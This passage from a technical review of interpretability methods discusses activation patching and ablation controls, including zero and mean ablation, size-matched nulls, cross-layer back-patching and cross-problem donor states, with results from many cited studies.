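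Three other replacements had almost no effect. Accuracy was 62.1% with average register states, 62.0% with noise matched in mean and variance, and 62.0% with registers from other images. Accuracy therefore depends on having ordinary register states, but they need not come from the image being classified. Replacing the CLS token with either zeros or averages reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. This shows that mean replacement can detect image-specific content where it exists.

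Parodi and colleagues replaced the states after every block, so the network could not rebuild them. A zero patch at one layer should be less disruptive.

In language models, zero and mean ablation often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K. Zero ablation lowered GSM8K performance by 40.6% and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%, compared with about 6% for disabling five random heads.

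Li and Subramani (2026) compared zeros with mean values more broadly in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks and five models. They built each task's circuit from the attention heads and MLPs that scored among the top 10% in at least half of the examples. They then replaced the circuit's activations with zeros and measured the drop in accuracy on that task and on the other five. When they used mean values instead, the 180 accuracy drops had a correlation of 0.97 with those from zeros. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons.

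The main finding about heads and MLPs also held. With one selection method, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than zeroing another task's circuit. With means instead of zeros, the difference was 1.6 points. These components were important but hardly specific to one task with either replacement.

This does not contradict the large differences that Li and Janson found for single components and whole circuits, because a correlation can be high even if one method always does more damage. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reached conflicting conclusions about the same neurons when it used zeros and when it used resampled values, so agreement between the methods in one study does not guarantee agreement in another.

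Comparing zero with the mean is a useful check only if the two values differ. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged a model by setting some of its weights to either zero or the average weight. The effects on the output typically differed by about 2%, because the average weight was close to zero. In the residual stream, the average state is usually far from zero, because states from unrelated texts share a large offset. A mean source, made by averaging clean states from other problems, would keep that offset, so it would be useful to compare with the zero source.

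### Size-matched nulls

Mean ablation still moves the residual stream, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any movement of that size. One remedy is to compare the real ablation with another change of equal norm. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this when it removes selected sparse autoencoder features. As a control, it picks other features at random until their combined contribution has nearly the same norm, and removes those instead.

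The most thorough test of this idea comes from Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence and carry a running state forward. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar x$ adds the vector $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia compared this with two artificial changes, or nulls:

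- The shuffled null adds $\Pi\Delta$, where $\Pi$ rearranges the coordinates in a random order. They averaged the results over ten orders.
- The sign-flip null adds $S\Delta$, where $S$ reverses the sign of each coordinate with probability one half. They used three random sets of signs.

Both nulls have the same length as $\Delta$ and enter the network at the same place, but their direction no longer reflects what the block computed. The content effect $C$ is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation. A positive $C$ means removing the block's actual output reduced accuracy more than an arbitrary change of equal size did.

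All tests used the same 50,000 images. In MambaVision-T, the smallest of three versions, removing a single block cost between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points of accuracy. The shuffled nulls did nearly the same damage. Averaged over the 12 blocks, $C$ was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval of [−0.044, +0.016], well within the ±0.10 points set as negligible before the main runs. With the sign-flip null, $C$ was −0.005 points. At the block where removal did the most damage, accuracy fell by 1.13 points with removal and 1.29 with the shuffled null. This block would have ranked as the most important in an ordinary ablation study, but the damage reflects the fragility of its position more than the importance of the block itself.

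The same test found clear content effects in two image models that use only attention:

| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Largest positive $C$ (points) | Average $C$ (points) | Content share $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | +0.19 | −0.016 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +1.0 | +0.071 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | +4.2 | −0.108 | 0.91 |

The average $C$ hides differences between blocks because positive and negative effects cancel. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the real ablation caused a 1.4-point drop, and the shuffled null caused a 10.1-point drop. Kousar and Zia point out that shuffling can move large values into coordinates that are normally small, which may make the null unusually harmful, so they added the sign-flip null, which leaves the size of every coordinate unchanged.

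MambaVision's small content effects are also less remarkable than they look, because removing one of its blocks does little damage to begin with. A block that costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. The content share $R$ corrects for this by comparing the content effects with the damage:

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{average squared content effect, less sampling error}}{\text{average squared damage}}$$

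Both averages are over a model's blocks. An $R$ of 0 means arbitrary changes of equal size explain all the damage, and an $R$ of 1 means the content effects are as large as the damage. By this measure, MambaVision-T is similar to Swin-T and far below DeiT-Small. The results therefore do not show that MambaVision-T's blocks compute nothing useful.

The results also depended on the score. When Kousar and Zia measured the log-probability of the correct class, almost every block of MambaVision-T differed slightly from its null. The rank of the correct class hardly differed, so they interpret the log-probability effects as changes in confidence. With larger images, the results depended on the block means too. The average $C$ was +0.23 points when they recalculated the means for those images, but −0.005 points when they reused the old ones.

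They also replaced each block's output with its output on another image. This did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks. One reason is that this resampling makes a change about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as mean ablation does. If two outputs vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2$, whereas the difference between one output and a fixed mean has variance $\sigma^2$. The same effect may partly explain why resampling did more damage than mean ablation in GPT-2 small.

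### Groups of blocks and whole-state patches

Content mattered much more when Kousar and Zia removed several blocks of MambaVision-T together. For these tests they used two shuffled nulls. One shuffled the coordinates differently in each block. The other shuffled them the same way in every block within a stage of the network, so changes that pointed in the same direction in the real ablation still did in the null.

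| Blocks removed together | Real ablation (points lost) | Different shuffles | Shared shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |

Removing all six attention blocks together did 6.96 times as much damage as the sum of the six separate removals. The content effect was 12.77 points even against the stricter null. The blocks evidently compensate for one another, so removing them one at a time hides most of what they contribute. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, the shared shuffle reproduced most of the extra damage. Only one of the four strongest pairs did significantly more damage than its null.

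Patching the whole residual state replaces the contributions of all earlier layers at that position, so it is more like removing a group of blocks than removing one block. MambaVision's single-block results are therefore no reason to expect clean and arbitrary states to perform equally well in such a patch.

Size-matched nulls can be adapted to patching. Replacing a failing state $f$ with a clean state $h$ adds $h - f$ to the stream, so the shuffled null is

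$$v_{\text{shuf}} = f + \Pi(h - f)$$

It moves the state exactly as far as the clean patch does and keeps the mix of large and small changes, which isotropic noise of the same length would lose.

Sign flips work less well here. For a clean patch, they set about half of the coordinates to their exact clean values, so the null contains much of the clean state. For a zero patch, where the change is $-f$, they erase about half of the coordinates and double the rest. The result typically has a cosine of about 0.71 with $f$, so it still points largely in the direction of the failing state that the zero patch was supposed to remove.

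## The cross-layer control

A cross-layer source comes from the same problem and the same clean run as the ordinary clean source, but from a different layer. If the experimenter patches layer $\ell$ and takes the state from layer $m$, the patch is

$$h_{\text{failing}}^{(\ell)} \leftarrow f\big(h_{\text{clean}}^{(m)}\big), \qquad m \neq \ell$$

In the simplest version, $f$ leaves the vector unchanged. This notation follows *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), which describes many methods of studying networks as variations on one patch. An ordinary clean patch has $m = \ell$, and a zero patch has $f(h) = 0$.

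Unlike random and zero vectors, a cross-layer state contains information from the clean run, because the model computed it while solving the same problem correctly. Comparing it with the clean source tests whether the state has to come from the layer being patched.

### Why a state can work at another depth

Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. If $u^{(k)}$ is everything that layer $k$ adds at the patched token, then for an earlier source layer

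$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(m)} + \sum_{k=m+1}^{\ell} u^{(k)}$$

The clean state at layer 14 is the state at layer 10 plus four additions, so anything the model had written by layer 10 is still there unless one of those additions cancelled it.

Later layers can often use a state from another depth. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran GPT-J on sentences that mentioned a country, such as the United States, saved the state at the last token of the name, and inserted it in place of the "x" in "The largest city in x". They tried every combination of source and target layer. Averaged over source layers, the model gave the right answer in 18% to 92% of cases, depending on the task. A case counted as a success if any target layer produced the right answer, so these rates overstate what one fixed pair of layers would achieve.

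### What changes along with the layer

When $m$ differs from $\ell$, at least four things change at once:

- Layers may represent the same information in different directions, so the layers above the patch may not be able to use the inserted state.
- The length of the state changes. The stream is a running sum, so states tend to get longer with depth.
- The model has done more or less of its computation by layer $m$ than by layer $\ell$, and it may have dropped some content along the way.
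- An earlier source skips layers $m+1$ to $\ell$, while a later source goes through layers $\ell+1$ to $m$ twice. In a 32-layer model patched at layer 14, the patched token passes through 28 layers in total with a source from layer 10, and 36 with one from layer 18.

An idealised stream gives a sense of how fast length and direction can drift. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. After $k$ layers, the state has length $\sqrt{k+1}$. The cosine between the states after $m$ and $\ell$ layers, with $m$ the smaller number, is $\sqrt{(m+1)/(\ell+1)}$. For a target state after 15 layers, which has length 4, this gives:

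| Layers behind the source state | Its length | Cosine with the target state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| 24 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 31 | 5.7 | 0.71 |

Real layers also add to directions already in use and erase earlier content, and real states share a large offset that raises their cosine similarity. Experimenters should therefore measure the length of the clean states at every layer and their cosine similarity to the state at the patched layer, and report both alongside the recovery rates.

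Evidence suggests that the content of a state also changes with depth. In the GPT-J experiments, inserted states did worse than a trained classifier almost only when they came from later source layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late states shift towards predicting the next token, which makes other attributes harder to use. Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, measured a similar loss in SmolLM3, a 36-layer language model. On sentences such as "The appointment is on Tuesday", a linear readout of the weekday from the last token had an $R^2$ of 1.00 at layer 3, 0.77 at layer 24 and 0.57 at the output. If each layer has its own readout, a rotation of the states alone would not explain the decline, so some of the weekday information had probably become harder for any linear readout to recover.

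Some similarity measures are unsuitable for this purpose. In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared layers of audio-language models using centered kernel alignment, a score that ignores rotation and overall scale. Two layers can score perfectly even if every state in one is twice as long as its counterpart in the other and points in a different direction, so inserting a state from one layer at the other could still fail completely.

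Their comparison, however, gives a reason to doubt that the same-layer state is the natural match. In the upper layers, states from failed trials most resembled states from successful trials at a different layer. The two runs may be at different stages of processing at the same layer, so a clean state from a neighbouring layer could be a better match for the failing run.

### Near and distant source layers

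A source from one layer earlier contains everything in the clean state except the output of layer $\ell$. If it repairs as many cases as the clean source, the repairs did not depend on that output. A nearby source is a weak control for content because it leaves the rest of the clean state in place, so it can't show whether the rest is essential.

A distant source layer removes or alters more, but it may do worse simply because its state is off-distribution at the patched layer. Early and late sources also fail differently. The last token of a chat prompt is often the same formatting token in every prompt, so its embedding is identical in the clean and failing runs. After only one or two layers, the state at that token probably contains little information about the problem. Inserting it is therefore close to removing the failing state, much like a zero patch but with a more realistic vector.

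A source activation from near the top layer largely encodes the next token, because the model has done almost all of its computation by then. If the remaining layers preserve that content, the patched run will begin its answer as the clean run did. The last-layer patches in Qwen showed that this is sometimes enough to repair the answer.

The result of a single cross-layer patch depends heavily on the source layer $m$. Tai describes the source only as a "cross-layer clean activation" and gives no layer number, so the label "layer-sensitive" could reflect either a slight or a severe mismatch in depth.

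### Repairing two-step questions

Most published cross-layer patches were meant to repair answers, not to serve as controls. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used them on questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The model can name Microsoft as the company and Satya Nadella as Microsoft's CEO, but may fail to combine the two steps. They took the state at the last token, where the model may have worked out "Microsoft", and inserted it just before the phrase "the company that created". They also blocked attention between the two parts of the question.

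On 46 questions, Vicuna-13B answered 19.57% correctly without a patch and 50% with one. The patched model got far more attempts, since a question counted as solved if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 combinations. The model answered 35.71% correctly when asked to think step by step, but it had only 20 tokens for both its reasoning and its answer.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, simplified the method and called it back-patching. They run a prompt, save a later layer's state at one token, and insert it at the same token in an earlier layer during a second run of the same prompt. The layers in between then process it again. They proposed that the model sometimes finishes the first step too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the facts needed for the second.

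The test used two-step questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. A question again counted as repaired if patching between at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer.

| Model | Possible layer pairs | Questions | Repaired, end of first step | Repaired, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
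| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

These rates are hard to interpret without a control source. Suppose a state with no useful content repaired a question with a probability of only 0.1% per layer pair, independently for each pair. Over 496 pairs, it would repair

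$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%$$

of the questions at least once. Results from neighbouring pairs are surely correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but only an experiment with a control source could establish it. Biran and colleagues also report that 100% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. That needs only one harmless pair per question, so it doesn't show that a typical back-patch is safe.

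Two patterns in their data do suggest something more than luck. Successful patches at the last token mostly moved activations from upper layers to lower ones, as the "too late" account predicts. In LLaMA 3 8B, the answer to the first step became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model got the whole question right and at layer 11.9 when it got it wrong. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, it became readable slightly earlier when the model got the question wrong.

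The successes also have a rival explanation. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests that the early layers recall the final answer too weakly, and that a richer late state makes them more likely to recall it. Both accounts predict that a late state will help in an early layer, so the successes alone are not evidence for one over the other.

A test with one fixed pair of layers gave a much smaller effect. In *Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025), a classifier selected which tokens in LLaMA 2 7B received their own layer-15 state at layer 8, and it chose nearly all of them. On 1,024 two-step questions, the share of correct answers rose from 18.45% to 23.63%, a net gain of about 6% of the original failures. The questions differ from those Biran and colleagues used, and many of the failures may involve facts the model hasn't learned, but the contrast gives some idea of how much being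 able to pick any pair of layers can matter.

Jan and colleagues also varied the source and target layers, using 128 questions. When they kept the source five layers above the target, accuracy peaked at source layers 10 to 12. In a second series, they widened the gap, starting with source layer 16 and target layer 14, then 17 and 13, and so on. Accuracy rose, then dipped slightly. Each step moved the source up and the target down together, so the series cannot separate the effect of distance from the effects of the two depths.

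### Moving late image states to earlier layers

Models that accept both pictures and text often do better when the same information comes as text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared picture and text versions of tasks, such as counting objects in a picture and counting words in a list. They found that the states of image tokens resemble those of the matching text more closely in later layers, and argued that this happens too late to improve the processing of the rest of the prompt. They therefore copied the late states of all image tokens back into earlier layers.

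Accuracy on picture tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points across five tasks and three models, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 17.8 points, and without the largest, the average is about 3.7. Each gain comes from the best combination of layers for that model and task. In a 40-layer model, the stated search range allows 399 pairs of layers, each with three window sizes. If the search and the reported gains used the same prompts, some of the smaller gains may come from selecting the best of many combinations.

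Nikankin and colleagues repeated the patch, sending the image states through the same layers up to ten times, and accuracy fell after the first pass in all but one combination of task and model. They attribute the decline to the states becoming more off-distribution with each pass. The result also counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that image tokens just need more computation, though the layers that work best for one pass may not be the best for several.

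To test that alternative directly, they back-patched the text versions of the tasks. Text gained less than pictures in about 79% of the comparisons, but it also had less room to improve. Qwen2-VL already solved 99.2% of the arithmetic problems in text form, compared with 67.6% in pictures. Inserting late states from a different picture would have been a fairer control.

The best layer pairs also varied widely, so there is no single distance at which late states start to help. For counting, the best pairs were 20→15 in Qwen2-VL and 36→5 in Gemma 3. For arithmetic, they were 11→7 in Qwen2-VL and 37→10 in Pixtral.

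### Serval's control for back-patching

Serval compared ordinary back-patching with back-patching a state from a prompt with a different answer. Both states come from the same later layer and enter at the same earlier one, so the depth mismatch and the repeated layers are the same in both cases. Any difference in accuracy should then come from the content of the state.

The prompts asked for a weekday after two successive shifts. Serval tried 78 pairs of layers on 210 prompts, then retested the two best pairs. The table shows accuracy with the prompt's own state minus accuracy with the other prompt's state, in percentage points.

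| Run | Prompts | Layer 16 to layer 13 | Layer 19 to layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 210, used to choose the pairs | +7.7 | +1.4 |
| Second | 420 | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Third | the original 210 | +7.6 [2.9, 12.4] | +1.4 [−2.4, 5.2] |
| Third | 420 new ones | +8.6 [5.0, 12.1] | −1.0 [−4.5, 2.4] |

In every run, one pair of layers clearly beat its control, but the second run had a different pair from the others. Serval concludes that back-patching gains this small do not reliably indicate where the model carries out the second step. That caution is justified, although the instability comes mainly from the second run. The 16→13 pair was ahead all four times, including on new prompts.

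Even a stable lead would not show that back-patching repairs answers. Accuracy was 33% to 40% in the first two runs when each prompt received its own state. In other tests in the paper, SmolLM3 solved 32% or 36% of two-step weekday prompts without a patch. If the back-patching runs are comparable, inserting the prompt's own state changed accuracy little, and much of the gap arose because inserting the other prompt's state lowered it. A source contrast should therefore always appear next to the unpatched result.

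### Layer offsets in audio models

Xiao and colleagues varied the target layer and kept the source layer fixed. They played models a conversation with a background sound, such as rain, in the first turn, and later asked them to identify the sound from four options. For each failed trial, the donor was a correctly answered trial with the same sound. In 16-turn conversations, inserting the donor's state at layer 25 of Qwen2.5-Omni raised accuracy on the failed trials from 13% to 75%. With donors that had a different sound, accuracy was 17%.

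Xiao and colleagues then inserted the same donor state at other depths. In both Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, patches worked well at the original layer and up to four layers above it. Patching eight layers below it raised accuracy by at most 7 points. They conclude that the recoverable information about the sound is concentrated in the middle and upper layers.

The sweep doesn't establish that, because the inserted vector contained the same information at every depth and only the receiving layer changed. Layer 17 may be unable to use a vector in layer 25's format, or the layers above it may have overwritten the vector while attending to the rest of the failed conversation. It may also be that no patch works at layer 17, not even the clean state from that layer. Serval found such a case in one-step weekday questions, where inserting the true state for a different starting day had no effect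 on the answer before layer 22 of SmolLM3 but worked from layer 28 onward. Inserting the donor's own layer-17 state at layer 17 would test this last possibility.

### Designing a sweep over source layers

A cross-layer control should cover several source layers on both sides of the patched one, for example at distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers. The experimenter runs each source twice, once unchanged and once rescaled to the length of the clean state at the patched layer:

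$$v = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{clean}}^{(\ell)} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{clean}}^{(m)} \rVert}\; h_{\text{clean}}^{(m)}$$

With eight source layers and 100 cases, this takes 1,600 patched runs, plus 100 for the clean source. As with the shortened clean states, rescaling matters mainly because it changes how much later additions alter the state's direction. If rescaling makes an early source work as well as the clean one, the difference in their effects came mostly from length.

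A learned translation between layers can test for a difference in format. The experimenter fits $f(h) = Ah + b$ on other problems to predict the state at layer $\ell$ from the state at layer $m$. If the translated state repairs as many cases as the clean one, the raw state probably repaired fewer because of its format. However, the fitted map also supplies the average state of the target layer, so the translated state's repairs are evidence of problem-specific content only if it repairs more cases than that average does.

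A random vector of the same length is also a useful reference point. If a cross-layer state repairs fewer cases than the random vector, as happened in one of Tai's audits, it must be disrupting the model in a way that the random vector does not. The clean source's advantage over the cross-layer state then partly reflects that disruption.

Patching in both directions between two layers separates the quality of a state from its fit with the depth. Let $p_{m \to \ell}$ be the recovery rate when the state from layer $m$ enters at layer $\ell$. The advantage of matching depths is

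$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(p_{\ell \to \ell} - p_{m \to \ell}\big) + \big(p_{m \to m} - p_{\ell \to m}\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the experimenter gets these recovery rates:

| | Enters at layer 14 | Enters at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| State from layer 14 | 60% | 50% |
| State from layer 20 | 40% | 30% |

The clean source leads the cross-layer source by 20 points at layer 14 and trails it by 20 points at layer 20, so $M$ is zero. The layer-14 state does better than the layer-20 state when patched into either layer. A comparison at layer 14 alone would have suggested sensitivity to depth.

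The experimenter should also decide before the sweep which source layers will count in the final comparison. Choosing a layer afterwards biases the comparison toward the clean source if that layer performed worst, or toward the control if it performed best.

If the clean source still has a clear lead, its state suits the patched depth better than the tested alternatives do, but this does not show that the computation happens at that depth. The model might finish the arithmetic at layer 8 and use layers 9 to 14 only to put the result into a form that layer 15 can use. The layer-14 state would then work better than the layer-8 state when patched in at layer 14, even though layer 14 did none of the arithmetic.

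A tie between an earlier-layer source and the same-layer source can be more informative about location. If patching the clean layer-8 state into layer 14 repairs the same cases as patching in the clean layer-14 state, those repairs do not depend on anything that layers 9 to 14 added at that token in the clean run. Either the useful content was already there by layer 8, or the layers above the patch can produce it.

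## Sources from other problems and other places

Random, zero and cross-layer sources don't test whether a state from the patched layer, saved while the model solved a different problem, would repair just as many answers. Random and zero vectors are unlike anything the model produces, and a cross-layer state comes from the same problem.

A cross-problem source tests this. For a failing prompt $x_i$, the experimenter picks another problem $x_j$ that the model solves, and patches

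$$h^{(\ell)}(x_i) \leftarrow h_{\text{clean}}^{(\ell)}(x_j), \qquad j \neq i$$

The clean state's lead over a random vector then splits into two parts:

$$p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{rand}} = (p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{other}}) + (p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{rand}})$$

The first part depends on the state coming from the right problem. The second comes from what clean states at that layer have in common, such as an offset or a tendency to start a worked solution.

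A good way to assign the donors is to shuffle the clean states among the problems so that no problem keeps its own. The inserted vectors are then the same set as in the clean condition, with the same lengths and large coordinates, and only their pairing with problems differs.

Four related controls test narrower explanations:

- A single reusable source is one clean state patched into every failing case. If the matching states do better, one fixed vector cannot account for all their repairs.
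- A same-rule source comes from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words or symbols. If the matching state does better, the rule alone is not enough.
- A wrong-to-wrong source comes from another failing run of the same prompt. If the clean state does better, swapping in just any realistic state for that prompt is not enough.
- The right state can also go into the wrong place, such as randomly chosen attention heads. If the selected heads do better, the repair depends on where the state goes.

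The wrong-to-wrong source requires two failing runs with different states. Under greedy decoding, running the same prompt twice gives identical states, so the experimenter has to sample the answers or pair the same problem with a second misleading riddle.

### Tai's donor checks

Tai tried a cross-problem source and a reusable source on the puzzle hijack in Qwen, patching only the last prompt token. The brackets give 95% intervals.

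| Layer | Source | Repaired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Own clean state | 18 of 30 | 60% [42, 76] |
| 26 | Another problem's clean state | 13 of 30 | 43% [27, 61] |
| 14 | Own clean state | 4 of 30 | 13% [5, 30] |
| 14 | Another problem's clean state | 6 of 30 | 20% [9, 38] |
| 26 | Own clean state | 19 of 31 | 61% [44, 76] |
| 26 | One fixed clean state | 17 of 31 | 55% [38, 71] |
| 26 | Random vector | 12 of 31 | 39% [24, 56] |
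| 26 | Zeros | 5 of 31 | 16% [7, 33] |

Tai concludes that substantial recovery at layer 26 does not require the matching problem's state, and adds that the checks do not prove that the sources are equivalent. Both statements are right, but the samples are too small to support much more.

The own state leads another problem's state by 17 percentage points at layer 26, with a sampling error of about ±25 points if the two rates are treated as independent. Pairing the results by problem cannot rescue the comparison. In the most favourable case, the own state repaired all 13 problems that the other state did, plus five more. An exact paired test then gives

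$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

and any other overlap gives a larger value. The lead is also probably too high, because Tai chose layer 26 for its high clean recovery on these same 30 cases. On larger samples at that layer, the own state repaired 47% and 40%, close to the 43% for another problem's state here.

The fixed state trails the own state by only two cases, or 6 points, but the interval for this difference runs from roughly −18 to +31, which includes both zero and advantages for the own state above Tai's 25-point margin. At face value, the own state's seven-case lead over the random vector would consist of two cases that need the right problem and five that any clean state could repair. However, the fixed state's five-case lead over the random vector is within sampling error, and only its 12-case lead over zeros is clear. The result also depends on which fixed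 state was chosen, since there is only one, as with a single random vector.

Layer 26 is so close to the output that a state from any solved problem might only need to start the answer well, which it could do if most worked solutions open with similar words.

### A correct state from another prompt, and another wrong state

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) ran both cross-problem and wrong-to-wrong controls on factual errors in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of 61 prompts, each sampled 20 times, 27 produced at least two correct and two false completions. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw and sometimes with Yangon. Each patch replaced one residual-stream state at the first generated token, where the runs first differ.

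| State patched into a wrong run | Corrected | 95% interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run, same prompt | 33.3% | [18.0, 53.3] | 24 |
| Correct run, different prompt | 12.5% | [5.9, 24.7] | 48 |
| Another wrong run, same prompt | 12.5% | [4.3, 31.0] | 24 |
| No patch, new sample | 10.4% | [4.5, 22.2] | 48 |

The last row is useful because sampling alone sometimes gives a correct answer. Akarlar concludes that the repair needs a correct state from the same prompt. The design is well suited to testing that conclusion, but the results do not establish it. The difference between the matched state and a correct state from another prompt has a p-value of 0.056, and the test treats 24 trials as independent although they come from only eight prompts.

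The matched rate is also uncertain. Akarlar's control comparison gives 33.3% at layer 20, but the sweep over layers gives 20.8% at that layer and reaches 33.3% only at layer 24, the highest of the 28 layers. Two other tests at layer 20 and the same step gave 29.2% and 12.5%. The average over all layers was 16.0%. If every layer had a true rate of 16% and was tested with 24 trials, the highest of the 28 measured rates would average about 31%, so the peak could be entirely due to selecting the best layer.

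Akarlar's main finding is that corrupting a correct run is much easier than correcting a wrong one. Patching states from wrong runs into correct runs corrupted them in up to 87.5% of trials, but Akarlar patched all the control sources into wrong runs. Patching one correct run's state into another correct run of the same prompt would show how much of the damage comes from the wrong run's state and how much from the replacement itself.

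### The same rule with different tokens, and the wrong heads

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* has larger samples and a cleaner separation of general from specific content. Its prompts contain three-token examples in which the third token repeats either the first (the rule ABA) or the second (ABB), and the model must complete a new example. With one example in the prompt, models often fail. The study takes states from prompts with ten examples and patches them into selected attention heads at the last position. For the ABA rule, with 200 prompts per cell, accuracy was:

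| Model | No patch | Donor with shared tokens | Same rule, different tokens | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the tokens made no difference, and the sample is large enough that an advantage from shared tokens of much more than 7 points is unlikely. The patched heads evidently supplied the rule in a form that works for any tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, donors with different tokens achieved 69% and 52% of the gain, so part of the effect depended on shared tokens. Copying the donor's answer cannot explain the gains in the fourth column, because that answer does not occur in the patched prompt.

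The random heads lay outside the circuit and received their states at the same positions. In Gemma and Qwen, their results were far below those of the selected heads. In Llama, they raised accuracy by 7 points, so a small part of the 23.5-point gain there might not depend on the choice of heads.

A further test used prompts with no examples, only the first two tokens of a sequence for the model to complete. Patching Gemma's rule and retrieval heads from an ABA donor made it follow ABA in 56% of cases, compared with 1% without a patch. On the same prompts, an ABB donor made it follow ABB in 72.5% of cases, compared with 7.5% without a patch. A general boost to the model's performance could not produce two different answers to the same prompt.

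In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) patched attention-head states from step-by-step solutions into direct-answer runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B. States from other questions moved the output towards that of the step-by-step run, but less than matching states did. Random activations did not have the same effect. Dura et al. infer that the useful signals were not limited to problem-specific tokens.

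### When the donor brings its own answer

A source from another problem can fail even if the repair needs only the clean state's general content. The source may contain the other problem's answer, and the patched model may output that answer instead of computing its own. The clean state then does better because the answer it carries is correct for the problem being tested.

The word-redefinition experiments in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* show how hard this is to exclude. An item might state that "small" means "big" and ask for a synonym of "small". The correct answer is then "big", and the familiar wrong one is "tiny". Patching in matched states restored almost the whole margin, while states from other items made it worse. The best of 50 random donor reassignments per model averaged −0.30, compared with at least 0.92 for matched states.

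Replacing only the state at the word "big" with one from another item, while keeping the other two patched states matched, was just as harmful. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model. The separate logits for the two words help explain why. In Gemma-2-2B, the matched patch lowered the wrong word's logit by 3.7 and left the right word's almost unchanged (+0.2). The replacement lowered the wrong word's logit by 6.0 but the right word's by 8.0.

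The donor states therefore suppressed the familiar wrong answer quite well. They failed because the right answer lost even more support, possibly because the donors brought in their own target words, such as "cold" from the item "hot means cold". According to the study, testing this would require donors with the same target word. A simpler first check would be to score the donor's target word as a third candidate.

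In *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer*, Nonesung, Siwathammarat and colleagues (2026) scored patched outputs for the donor's answer. They tested models that answer questions about a passage shown as an image and do much worse in Thai than in English. For each Thai question, they patched in the state at the last prompt position after the final layer from the English run of the same question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 43.0% of previously failed questions then gave at least a partial match to the correct English answer. With donors from other English questions, this fell to 4.4%, and exact matches fell from 24.3% to zero. The share of Latin characters in the output fell much less, from 76.2% to 60.7%. Recovering the answer therefore depended on using a donor from the same question, while the change of script largely did not.

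That donor could have supplied the answer, so Nonesung and colleagues do not conclude that the Thai run already contained it. With mismatched donors, 16.1% of the outputs partly matched the donor's answer and 2.0% matched it exactly. These figures may understate how often the patch transferred the donor's answer, because a patch after the final layer can directly set only the first output token, and the model must generate the rest from an unrelated passage. Checking whether the first token came from the donor's answer would be a more sensitive test.

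To see how donor-answer scoring changes the interpretation of a repair experiment, suppose clean states repair 60 of 100 failures and states from other problems repair 30. The 30-point gap looks like evidence that the clean state's problem-specific content did much of the work. Now suppose the 70 unrepaired runs end as follows:

| Final answer after the cross-problem patch | Version 1 | Version 2 |
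|---|---|---|
| The donor's answer | 0 | 35 |
| The original wrong answer | 60 | 25 |
| Something else | 10 | 10 |

In version 1, patching in states from other problems mostly left the hijacked answer in place. In version 2, it removed the hijacked answer in 35 more cases, but the model gave the other problem's answer instead. A state with the same general content but no answer might have repaired some of those 35 cases, so the gap no longer shows that the repair needed problem-specific information.

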